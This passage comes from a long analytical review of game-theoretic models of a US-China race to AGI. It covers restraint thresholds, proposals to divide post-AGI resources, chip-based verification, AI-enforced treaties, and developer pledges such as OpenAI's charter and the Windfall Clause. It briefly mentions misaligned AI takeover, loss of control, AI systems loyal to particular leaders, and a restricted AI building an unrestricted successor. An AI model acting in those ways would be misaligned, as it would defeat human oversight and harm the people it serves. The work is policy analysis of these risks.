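In a second version of the model, AGI may arrive in any of a series of rounds, and countries can respond to their rivals. Each keeps to the baseline but threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does. Accelerating first then helps only if AGI arrives before the rival reacts. If the temptation is 24, the cost is 15, and ordinary AI earns the same whatever the countries do, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving before the rival reacts is below 62.5 percent. The result is encouraging, but it assumes that a country will notice its rival accelerating within one round.

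Income from ordinary AI can also support restraint. Suppose each country has to choose one strategy and keep to it until AGI arrives, and the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round. Restraint is then stable if it earns each country at least 1 point more per round than accelerating alone would. Trade in chips or access to a rival's models could provide this extra income, if accelerating meant losing them. Such gains are more credible than a promised share of AGI's proceeds, because both sides receive them now and can cut them off. But they become less effective as AGI gets closer. If the chance of arrival is 50 percent per round, restraint has to earn at least 9 points more per round.

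Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In his first game, the American and Chinese economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage despite the shared gain from cooperating. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to others. Repeated play helps cooperation in one of these RAND models and hurts it in the other, so negotiators cannot assume that repeated dealings will make them more cooperative.

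*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches an even bleaker result because its model makes states care about relative capability. A state's security equals its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. The coefficient works much like *k* in Grieco's formula. Any state that slows down for safety loses ground, so both cut safety to the minimum. The payoff doesn't include danger to both sides, which largely explains why nothing in the game restrains them.

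### When shared progress encourages racing

Shared gains can also work against restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed pace. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both sides' profits. Fudenberg and Koh have firms in mind but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

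Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a competitor's income by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. If both race, their incomes grow by about 10 percent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, their incomes grow by about 5 percent. Restraint therefore lowers each side's annual growth by 5 percentage points, and they can sustain it only if racing carries at least a 5 percent chance of disaster each year.

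If the rivals become less hostile, so that one side's progress lowers the other's income by only 5 percent, racing together brings growth of 15 percent and restraint brings 7.5 percent. The danger needed to sustain restraint then rises from 5 to 7.5 percent a year, because competitors hold back partly to avoid the harm a race would do them, and that harm is smaller when they are less hostile.

In Roussel's and Abraham's models, a guaranteed share makes restraint easier because it compensates a country for coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the gain comes from faster progress, so a country gets more of it by racing. An offer of shared gains will therefore help most if a country receives them for slowing down or for losing. A general expectation that everyone will profit from AI is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case, and may encourage both sides to speed up.

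In these models, concealment also makes restraint harder. A competitor that can develop a model in secret for some time before releasing it can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. The longer it can keep the model secret, the more tempting this becomes.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs used to justify an American race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. These beliefs are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. If both are true, they say, a race exposes even the leading country to three dangers.

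The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centers before the United States finished building it. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but one this large would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem, because China would keep up if it could steal the technology and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

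A race also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its own system. Superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for other states to catch up, and that speed would also leave very little time to improve methods of control. Losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army.

Finally, the few people in control of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory might therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. That risk should worry voters and legislators, but it does less to restrain the people who expect to be in control.

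In their model, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They conclude that states could rely on inspections that are far from perfect. Like Vaynman and Volpe, they doubt that arms control can work for AI in general. But they think a superintelligence project would be easier to recognize because it would need enormous data centers and would not yet be part of the ordinary economy. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make it harder to detect.

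The result in this table depends mostly on the figure of 2 for racing alone. An advocate of racing would put it above 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of a rival outweighs fear of disaster. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, but a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent would reverse that decision without offering either country any money. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

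### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the payoffs it attributes to advocates of racing and changes them in three steps. The last column shows how sure a state would have to be that its rival will hold back before doing so itself.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
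| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| After adding the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The dangers include misaligned AI taking over, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a chain of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that solving the technical problem of alignment would directly remove only the danger of a misaligned AI takeover. They also argue that racing makes alignment harder. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it.

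They doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that could overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm a rival whose AI was only slightly weaker, and a large lead would be hard to keep because other governments could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers. A very rapid burst of progress might create a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. Anything that makes coming second less dangerous lowers W, so if they are right, W may already be well below 1 without any promise to share.

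The benefits of cooperation that raise the payoff from 3 to 5 also come mostly from safety. States could develop safety techniques together, prevent misuse and reduce the risk of military escalation. Greater wealth accounts for almost none of this increase. The numbers also understate the paper's argument, because the second row lowers the value of mutual racing but not of racing alone, although most of the dangers the paper describes would threaten a lone racer as well. The paper warns readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, so the 33 percent is just an illustration.

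Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. They pointed to low government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the number of open-weight models. A government that raced because it thought a race had begun might therefore start one.

### Shared danger and shared gains compared

Danger does most of the work in these models. The table gives the amount needed to make restraint stable in the worked examples.

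| | Danger needed without extra sharing | Danger needed with extra sharing | Sharing needed if racing were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | C of 1.59 | C of 0.81 if the loser gets 0.3 | Equal prizes |
| Abraham and colleagues | Cost of 24 | Cost of 12 if the second prize rises from 20 to 60 | Equal prizes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | 5% a year | 7.5% a year if rivals harm each other less | No amount is enough |

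If racing were perfectly safe, any difference between the winner's and loser's prizes would be a reason to race, so the two sides would have to agree in advance to share equally to avoid a race. If racing is dangerous enough, both sides can hold back without sharing anything. But sharing can halve the level of danger needed for them to hold back, which matters if governments think the danger is real but moderate.

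A reward that a state receives only if it shows restraint would be an exception. In Abraham's example, such a reward would outweigh the temptation to race, even if racing were safe, as long as it was worth more than 24 points. This kind of reward is closer to the conditional offers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to Drexler's general prospect of abundance.

Neither danger nor sharing the gains reliably stops two states that are already racing. In Abraham's one-round game, both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates. The other therefore gains nothing by holding back, however large the danger is, and will accelerate too unless the prizes are equal.

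### Two states, known payoffs and promises that hold

These models treat each country as a single decision-maker, although Roussel and colleagues note that American leaders also have to win elections. A share of the gains that compensates the country as a whole may do little for the officials or company executives who decide whether to race. There are also more than two possible developers. Snidal found that additional states make concern about relative gains less of an obstacle to cooperation, but in a race any additional state may refuse to pause. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

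The models also assume that the contest ends when one state reaches superintelligence. But a losing state that kept developing its own system could still lose control of it. A guaranteed share of the gains would therefore make the world safe only if it led the loser both to show restraint during the race and to stop afterward.

In most of the models, both sides see the danger as equally great, and the case for restraint can fail if they disagree. In Abraham's example with a temptation of 24, suppose one country rates the danger at 30 and the other at 10. The first would hold back if the second did, but the second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first will accelerate too if it knows this. Because the less worried government decides the outcome, convincing only Washington or only Beijing of the danger achieves little. Katzke and Futerman's hope that rational states will trust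 each other also requires each state to know that the other sees the same danger.

The benefit of a promise to share depends on how likely the states think the winner is to keep it. In the example with level states, the guarantee of 0.3 lowered the threshold for C from 1.59 to 0.81. If each state thinks there is an even chance that the winner will keep the promise, the threshold falls only to 1.20, half the reduction. If neither state believes the promise, the threshold stays at 1.59.

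An agreement to share the prize can be worse than no agreement if it binds only states that respect the pause. Suppose the winner must give the loser 15 percent of its prize. If every winner complies, the threshold is 0.96. But if a state that broke the pause and won would also refuse to share, the threshold rises to 1.81, higher than with no agreement, because only states that respected the pause would give anything up.

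An AI catastrophe would harm both the winner and the loser of the race, whatever either had promised. States would still need to know whether their rivals were racing, but they would not have to rely on the generosity of a winner that no longer needed them.

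## A proposed US-China division of resources after AGI

In March 2026, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argued that the United States and China could agree on how to divide future resources while each still has a real chance of losing the AI race. Once a country has won, it has little reason to share. He compares the agreement to home insurance, which can benefit both the homeowner and the insurer only if they agree on it before lightning strikes the house.

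### What an even chance of everything is worth

In Moorhouse's example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Each country thinks it has an even chance of gaining the advantage.

Under logarithmic utility, every tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable. Going from 1 unit to 10,000 takes four such increases, so an even chance of ending with 1 or 10,000 is worth as much as two of them, or a guaranteed 100 units. Each country should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 to the race. An equal split would give each of them 5,000 units, or 50 times that amount. Together, the two countries need only 200 units to match the value of racing, so the deal leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide.

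A country that is ahead will ask for more. If its chance of winning is *p*, the race is worth 4*p* tenfold increases to it. A favorite with a 90 percent chance needs at least 3,981 units, so it gains from an equal split. At about 92 percent it needs 5,000, and beyond that it will refuse an equal split. The underdog will accept almost any share, so some deal is always possible in theory. But when the favorite's chance reaches 99 percent, it will demand at least 91 percent of the total.

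The example assumes that both governments agree on the odds, but both would still prefer an equal split even if each were 92 percent sure of its own victory.

### Which kind of utility describes governments

These results depend heavily on logarithmic utility. If a government instead values every additional unit equally (linear utility), an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 is worth 5,000.5, so both countries would turn down a guaranteed 5,000. Whatever the odds, the two countries together would need 10,001 units to accept a deal, because that is the total they would hold after a race. The deal has only 10,000 to divide, which leaves it 1 unit short, whereas logarithmic utility gave a surplus of 9,800.

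Utility that rises with the square root of resources lies between these two cases. Four times the resources are then worth twice as much, and the favorite rejects an equal split once its chance of winning passes about 70 percent.

| Favorite's chance of winning | Least the favorite accepts (logarithmic) | Surplus (logarithmic) | Surplus (square root) | Surplus (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 | 4,900 | −1 |
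| 70% | 631 | 9,353 | 4,115 | −1 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,016 | 1,763 | −1 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,688 | 930 | −1 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 879 | 193 | −1 |

A government with linear utility could still gain from a deal if the race itself might be destructive. If racing has a 10 percent chance of leaving both countries with nothing, the two need only 9,001 units between them to accept a deal, which creates a surplus of about 1,000. Danger would then be the only reason to cooperate, as in most of the race models.

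Governments act as if they are very averse to losing what they have. None would stake its independence on a coin toss for twice its wealth, and a country reduced to 1 unit in Moorhouse's example would have lost nearly everything. This supports something like logarithmic utility when resources are very low. It is weaker evidence about whether a government that is already safe would prefer a certain 5,000 units to a gamble on 10,000. Moorhouse notes that for some moral goals, twice the resources can do twice the good. A government that wanted to spread its political system as widely as possible might value additional resources in the same way.

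A deal is also worth less to a government that cares about its rank. If a government gives equal weight to its own resources and to the ratio of its resources to its rival's, both measured logarithmically, it rejects an equal split once its chance of winning the race passes 64 percent. If it cares only about the ratio and has even odds of winning, an equal split is worth exactly as much to it as the race. Most governments are probably less willing to risk their survival than anything else. An agreement that guaranteed each side's survival might therefore bring most of the benefit of one that divided all future resources equally, and would be far easier to negotiate.

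### Why waiting is costly

The surplus shrinks as the likely winner becomes clear, so Moorhouse thinks both countries should prefer an early deal. This holds even when one country is already ahead and the odds might become more even, because the surplus would fall more if the odds became more lopsided than it would rise if they evened out. For example, if the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning today, the surplus is 8,409. If that chance is equally likely to be 65 or 95 percent a year from now, the surplus will be either 9,577 or 3,688, which averages 6,633.

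The United States, as the favorite, may still want to wait. If the two countries always share the surplus equally, it would get 5,789 units from a deal today, but it values the prospect of a deal in a year as much as a guaranteed 6,503. China would get 4,211 today and values waiting at only 2,981. Together, the two values of waiting come to 9,484, less than the 10,000 units available, so a different split today could leave both countries better off than waiting. For example, China could offer the United States 6,700 and keep 3,300.

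With linear utility, there is no surplus to lose, so waiting loses nothing. The urgency therefore depends on the same assumption as the deal itself. Governments have not begun to discuss anything this ambitious. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University.

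### Growing in step

An early agreement would have to hold even if one country later found that it could take everything, which is an extreme case of the commitment problem. Moorhouse's first solution is to keep either country from reaching that position by having both grow roughly in the proportion they agreed on. Each would retaliate if the other grew too fast or tried to seize more than its share.

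This can work only if each country can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach would be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation to give up a quick gain.

Preventing a decisive breach is the most demanding of these. Suppose a country with 5,000 units under the deal could attempt a breach that would win it all 10,000. Under logarithmic utility, if failure would cost the country half of what it has, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 50 percent. If failure would leave it with 1 unit, the chance would have to be above 92 percent. Mild retaliation is enough to stop a country from building a few extra data centers, but not from making a bid for dominance that it expects to win.

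Rivals have sometimes kept themselves vulnerable for this reason. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses so that each could still retaliate against the other. Moorhouse suggests that the United States and China might similarly keep a way to disable each other's AI. A country would then need a much larger lead before it could safely break the deal.

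Observing AI is harder than counting missile silos, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building checks into AI chips. A secure processor on each chip would report how the chip had been used, or block uses that broke the rules. If the two sides could not agree on a trusted design, each could make its own processor and every chip would carry both. The chip would lock if the two processors' results differed, so a secret weakness in one would not be enough to defeat the system.

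Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one chip in a thousand, a country that slipped in 1,000 compromised chips would have a 63 percent chance of being caught, rising to 99 percent for 5,000 chips. This would protect well against a large secret training project. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model, and sampling would almost never find a single bad chip.

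An agreement could also have an expiry date. Moorhouse suggests that an initial deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what Antarctica would be worth. A short agreement requires less trust from each government, but it also provides less insurance, because whichever country is stronger when it expires will demand better terms, and both may race to be in that position.

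### AI as the enforcer

*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that credits its main idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, is named after the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. Great powers have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, and the essay suggests that AI could fill this gap. An AI system controlling weapons might come with strong guarantees, which no general or president can offer, that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. Rivals could then give up their own armed forces in return for what the agreement promised them.

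Moorhouse describes several ways AI could enforce such a deal. Each country could give an AI system the power to retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet Union built a crude system of this kind, called Dead Hand, to launch its nuclear missiles if an attack had killed its leaders. A country could also let an AI system damage the country's own assets if its government broke the deal. Or the two countries could build a joint military force, run by AI and strong enough to punish either of them.

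*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them, and explains why such guarantees would be hard to provide. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests. Even if they could, a rival would have to confirm that every known system was safe and that no secret ones existed. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that led to them. It might also help build a successor without such limits, so each generation would have to pass the restrictions on to the next. If developers made the restrictions permanent, they could not correct mistakes in them.

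Older ways of showing good faith would not help much either. A country can prove that it means to fight by taking an expensive step in advance, such as mobilizing troops, but this kind of step cannot prove that it will hold back after winning, because an aggressive government would gladly do the same and wait. Patell and Guest see more promise in forfeitable deposits like those Justen suggested. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, where the host could destroy them, and use them remotely. But AI may create so much wealth that a deposit large enough to matter today would later seem trivial.

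*Freeing Thucydides* replies to some of these doubts. Verification need not be perfect, because both sides will accept some risk if the alternative is much worse. AI systems could inspect each other's internal workings, which human negotiators cannot do, or train a successor together. Leaders might also come to trust AI gradually, as it took over more of their armies and economies. The essay acknowledges that a rival might gain a decisive advantage while this was being worked out. One commenter thought that rising stakes could just as easily make the uncertainty intolerable and lead to war. The proposal therefore depends on AI making promises enforceable before it makes one country dominant, and nobody has shown that it will.

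This conflicts with the case for an early deal. The gains are greatest while the odds are even, but AI that both sides trust to enforce a deal will probably not exist that early. Suppose two evenly matched countries can either sign an unreliable agreement now or wait for a perfectly enforceable one, and that one of them will be a 90 percent favorite by the time it is available. If they would then share the surplus equally, waiting is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 4,587 units, which is almost as much as an equal split today. If the collapse of the early agreement would leave them racing at even odds, signing early is the better choice only if the agreement is at least 98 percent likely to hold.

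If the favorite would instead keep the whole surplus, waiting is worth only 158 units, less than an early agreement with a 12 percent chance of holding. A weak early agreement is therefore most useful against a rival that would bargain ruthlessly once ahead, but such a rival is also the most likely to break it.

### One AI with two owners

If the two countries developed AI together, neither could get far ahead of the other. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading laboratory from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into "OpenSeek". The merged laboratory would develop a single model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The countries would also divide the computing power for running them roughly equally, because a country that could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival would gain little from having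 the same model.

The leader could let its rival catch up at almost no cost by giving it a copy of its best model. But a country that promised to share its models could secretly keep its best one and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib think a joint laboratory would solve this problem as long as it remained the best in the world. Each country would still have to be sure that the other wasn't hiding a better laboratory, so the joint project would reduce the need for inspection but not remove it.

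A joint AI could also make decisions for both countries, and its designers would have to decide how much weight to give each country's interests. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proved that owners with different beliefs can usually do better than they would under equal and permanent weights, even though such weights seem fair. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob will share a cake of unknown color. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. If they split it, each gets 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 90 percent of 30, or 27.

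Both prefer the bet, although neither cares about the color. Critch and Russell showed that any efficient joint policy, meaning one that cannot be improved for one owner without making the other worse off, includes bets of this kind. The AI should start with an agreed weight for each owner, and multiply it by the probability that the owner's original beliefs gave to what the AI has since observed:

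current weight = starting weight × probability the owner gave to the observations

Suppose the United States and China start with equal weights, and the United States thinks an event is 80 percent likely while China thinks it is 40 percent likely. If the event happens, the American weight becomes twice the Chinese one. After three such events, if they are independent and all happen, it is eight times as large. If the two countries had agreed on all the probabilities, their weights would have stayed equal.

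The result makes joint ownership more attractive at the start, because each country expects events to prove it right. Critch and Russell hope this will help prevent races, but they add that the owners must still be willing to honor the contract after the bets are settled. A government whose weight had fallen to a ninth of the total would have a strong reason to take back control. The most efficient agreement may therefore be harder to keep than a cruder one that guaranteed each country a minimum weight.

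A reader called OscarD suggested another bet of this sort in reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of Moorhouse's paper that he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as finm. The two countries would build one "consensus" superintelligence and let it reason about morality from both Western and Chinese texts. Each government might agree because it expected such reasoning to vindicate its own system. OscarD preferred this to dividing the universe into two camps, which could still threaten each other, fight or waste resources in competition. Neither government seems likely to take that bet, since a ruling party that lost it would have agreed in advance to its own replacement.

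### Nuclear weapons and the loser's share

Moorhouse assumes that the loser of the race will be left with almost nothing. Fearon disputes this in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation, so a country with nuclear weapons would remain very hard to conquer or coerce.

To escape retaliation, the leader would need either to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons in a surprise attack or to build an almost perfect defense. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time, and the rival could add decoys. Suppose the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 such targets. It would destroy them all only 13 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per target, it would succeed 82 percent of the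 time. No country could rehearse the whole operation, so the attacker would have no good way to know which figure was right.

A defense would face similar problems. Missiles can change course at random, and even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop a bomb delivered another way. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. Fearon adds that a rival could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

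Wealth would not solve the problem either. North Korea has a tiny economy and 2 percent of China's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country can outbid a much richer opponent if it cares more about what is at stake, as it is likely to when fighting for its survival.

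He allows some exceptions. AGI could help a country seize territory that its opponent doesn't consider vital, and China might use it in an attack on Taiwan. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a rival's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. His argument is strongest against claims that AGI would make a major nuclear power helpless. It is less certain over several decades, because it depends on the weaker country adapting its forces as fast as the leader finds ways to attack them.

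If Fearon is right, the value of Moorhouse's deal depends on what nuclear weapons would protect. The table shows the same calculation with logarithmic utility and larger shares for the loser.

| Loser keeps | Winner gets | Guaranteed amount worth as much as an even chance | Surplus from a deal | Chance of winning at which the favorite rejects an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,800 | 92% |
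| 10 | 9,990 | 316 | 9,368 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 73% |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,899 | 202 | 55% |

Nuclear weapons can protect what a country already has, which is 10 units in the example. This hardly changes the case for a deal, because nearly all the resources are still to come. Deterrence would not give the loser a share of the leader's new industries or of resources in space that nobody owns yet. The surplus falls sharply only if the loser can also keep growing on its own, as it might if it were only a year or two behind.

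Deterrence would do much more to make the deal easier to keep. A country would gain less by breaking the agreement if its rival could still retaliate, because it could not safely attack. The loser would also have less reason to start a war to stop the winner. But governments will act on what they believe about AI, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection. If Beijing thought that American AI was about to make Chinese missiles useless, it might attack even if Fearon was right. Doubt can help, since a country that isn't sure a decisive advantage is possible needs less reassurance than one that expects to face it, as Patell and Guest point out.

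### Deciding before anyone understands the stakes

Leaders who divide future resources before AGI will not know what those resources are worth or what their successors will want to do with them. Moorhouse treats this as the main objection to early deals. In the 1990s the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. A government could make a similar mistake for a whole country, and later generations might be unable to undo it.

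Moorhouse suggests safeguards such as capping the fraction of future resources that any deal may cover, and agreeing that a future AI model would cancel the deal if it judged that one side had seriously misunderstood the terms. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Moorhouse's summary, would go further and write down only the general principles of exchange, leaving wiser people in the future to work out the details. He suspects that a wise deal would look quite different from anything Moorhouse described.

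Each of these safeguards weakens the insurance. A country that later pulls ahead will want to argue that it misunderstood the terms, and vague principles give it more to argue about. The country that falls behind needs terms that are hard to escape. A narrow agreement with firm terms, such as a guarantee of each country's territory and a minimum share of computing power, would reduce the harm from a mistake without making the agreement easy for the stronger country to abandon.

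Michael Dickens, another reader, thought that two countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until they knew how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a ban. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people could keep using today's AI. The two countries would not have to agree in advance on how to divide future resources, but they would still have to verify each other's compliance, probably for many years.

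### Countries outside the deal

Moorhouse's basic case for a voluntary agreement is that it benefits everyone who signs and harms nobody else. A division of the future between Washington and Beijing would not clearly meet that standard. Almost four in five people live in other countries, which get none of the 10,000 units that the two powers divide in the example. Those countries might still prefer this to a world with a single dominant power, since they could at least choose between two. But the joint military force that enforced the deal would be strong enough to stop them from objecting.

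Even the citizens of the two powers might be left out. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AI systems were loyal to particular leaders, those leaders could agree to take everything for themselves and make the arrangement permanent. Small agreements could lead to this quickly, because each one would make the next easier to enforce.

For now, smaller countries have some bargaining power because the US and China are competing. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* suggests that middle powers could demand access to the most advanced American AI by threatening to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They might later insist on being able to shut down American data centers. The threat works only while China is a rival buyer, so a deal between the US and China could remove this bargaining power. Smaller countries would also depend on the two powers for verification. Aarne and Petrie note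 that other countries could trust a chip with one American and one Chinese security processor only if they were confident that the two sides would not collude.

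## Developers' promises to share gains or stop competing

If two developers signed a contract to share the profits from AGI, a court could make the winner pay. No court can hold countries to a deal, so Moorhouse and others look to chips, deposits or AI systems for enforcement. Shared gains should therefore have a better chance of slowing a race between companies than one between states.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

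In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. (It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

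OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI that benefited everyone. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to setting enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning, at zero. OpenAI should therefore have had no reason to cut corners to overtake a careful rival.

But OpenAI declared this promise without signing a contract with any rival, so rivals had no obvious basis for suing if it kept competing. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to success, and would do so when it had the most to lose by stopping. The clause also offered nothing to OpenAI's employees and investors, who would have owned part of a company that had agreed to stop competing.

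*Our principles*, which OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026, does not include the promise (Altman, 2026). Altman expects only "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. It also quoted Altman's view that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring.

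Sharing of this kind doesn't require OpenAI to slow down. If a company shares AI by selling it to as many people as possible, it will share more by competing harder. Altman gives universal prosperity as a reason for buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is still relatively small.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI developers make a legally binding promise, years in advance, to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The amount would depend on the size of the profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profits within its bracket. The last column shows their worked example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268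 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Share donated | Donation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2,412 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2,320 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, because profits are only 1.9% of world output |
| **Total** | | **$488.12 billion** |

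The company would give away about a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that signing in 2019 would cost about $650 million for a company with a 1 percent chance of ever owing this much each year. Their discount rate of 10 percent, applied over the 41 years to 2060, gives something closer to $1 billion. American courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the company promises it, so O'Keefe and colleagues thought directors could sign without breaching their duty to shareholders.

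Signing was cheap only because the windfall was unlikely and far away. If the company had a 10 percent chance of owing the same payments in ten years, the promise would cost about $190 billion, and few boards could defend that. Moorhouse argues for an early deal between states for the same reason. *Democratising AI* (2023) still described the clause as a proposal, and no leading developer appears to have signed one since.

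The clause would probably not have slowed the race much. Donations go to the public rather than to the losing companies, so they don't make coming second more attractive. A company whose profits reached half of world output would donate about 44 percent of them and still keep more than a quarter of everything the world produced. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories always to gain by earning more, and to remain competitive with companies that had not signed. Those aims are sensible in a plan for dividing a windfall, but they preserve the incentive to win the race. The hope for less rivalry rested on donations that could cross borders and might make countries compete less bitterly for AI's benefits.

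### Caps on investors' returns

OpenAI's profit cap came closer to changing incentives. From 2019, its first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap as a way to share benefits and to remove the incentive to capture unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

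Suppose a cautious plan is certain to earn investors $100 billion, while a reckless one has an even chance of earning them $500 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $250 billion on average, and they prefer it. If their returns are capped at $100 billion, it is worth only $50 billion on average, and they prefer the cautious plan. The cap makes investors' gains level off by contract, whereas Drexler's argument has to assume that the value people place on further gains levels off. But the cap affects the choice only when a plan could earn more than the cap. If the cautious plan were certain to earn $10 billion and the reckless one had an even chance of earning $50 billion or nothing, the cap would make no difference. A cap of 100 times their investment therefore leaves a lot of room for recklessness.

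OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, when it completed a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept control and received about a quarter of the company in place of its claim on everything above the cap. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino 2026) reports that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement around the same time. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, argues that the nonprofit's control means little because nine of its 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company.

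### Market share and capital

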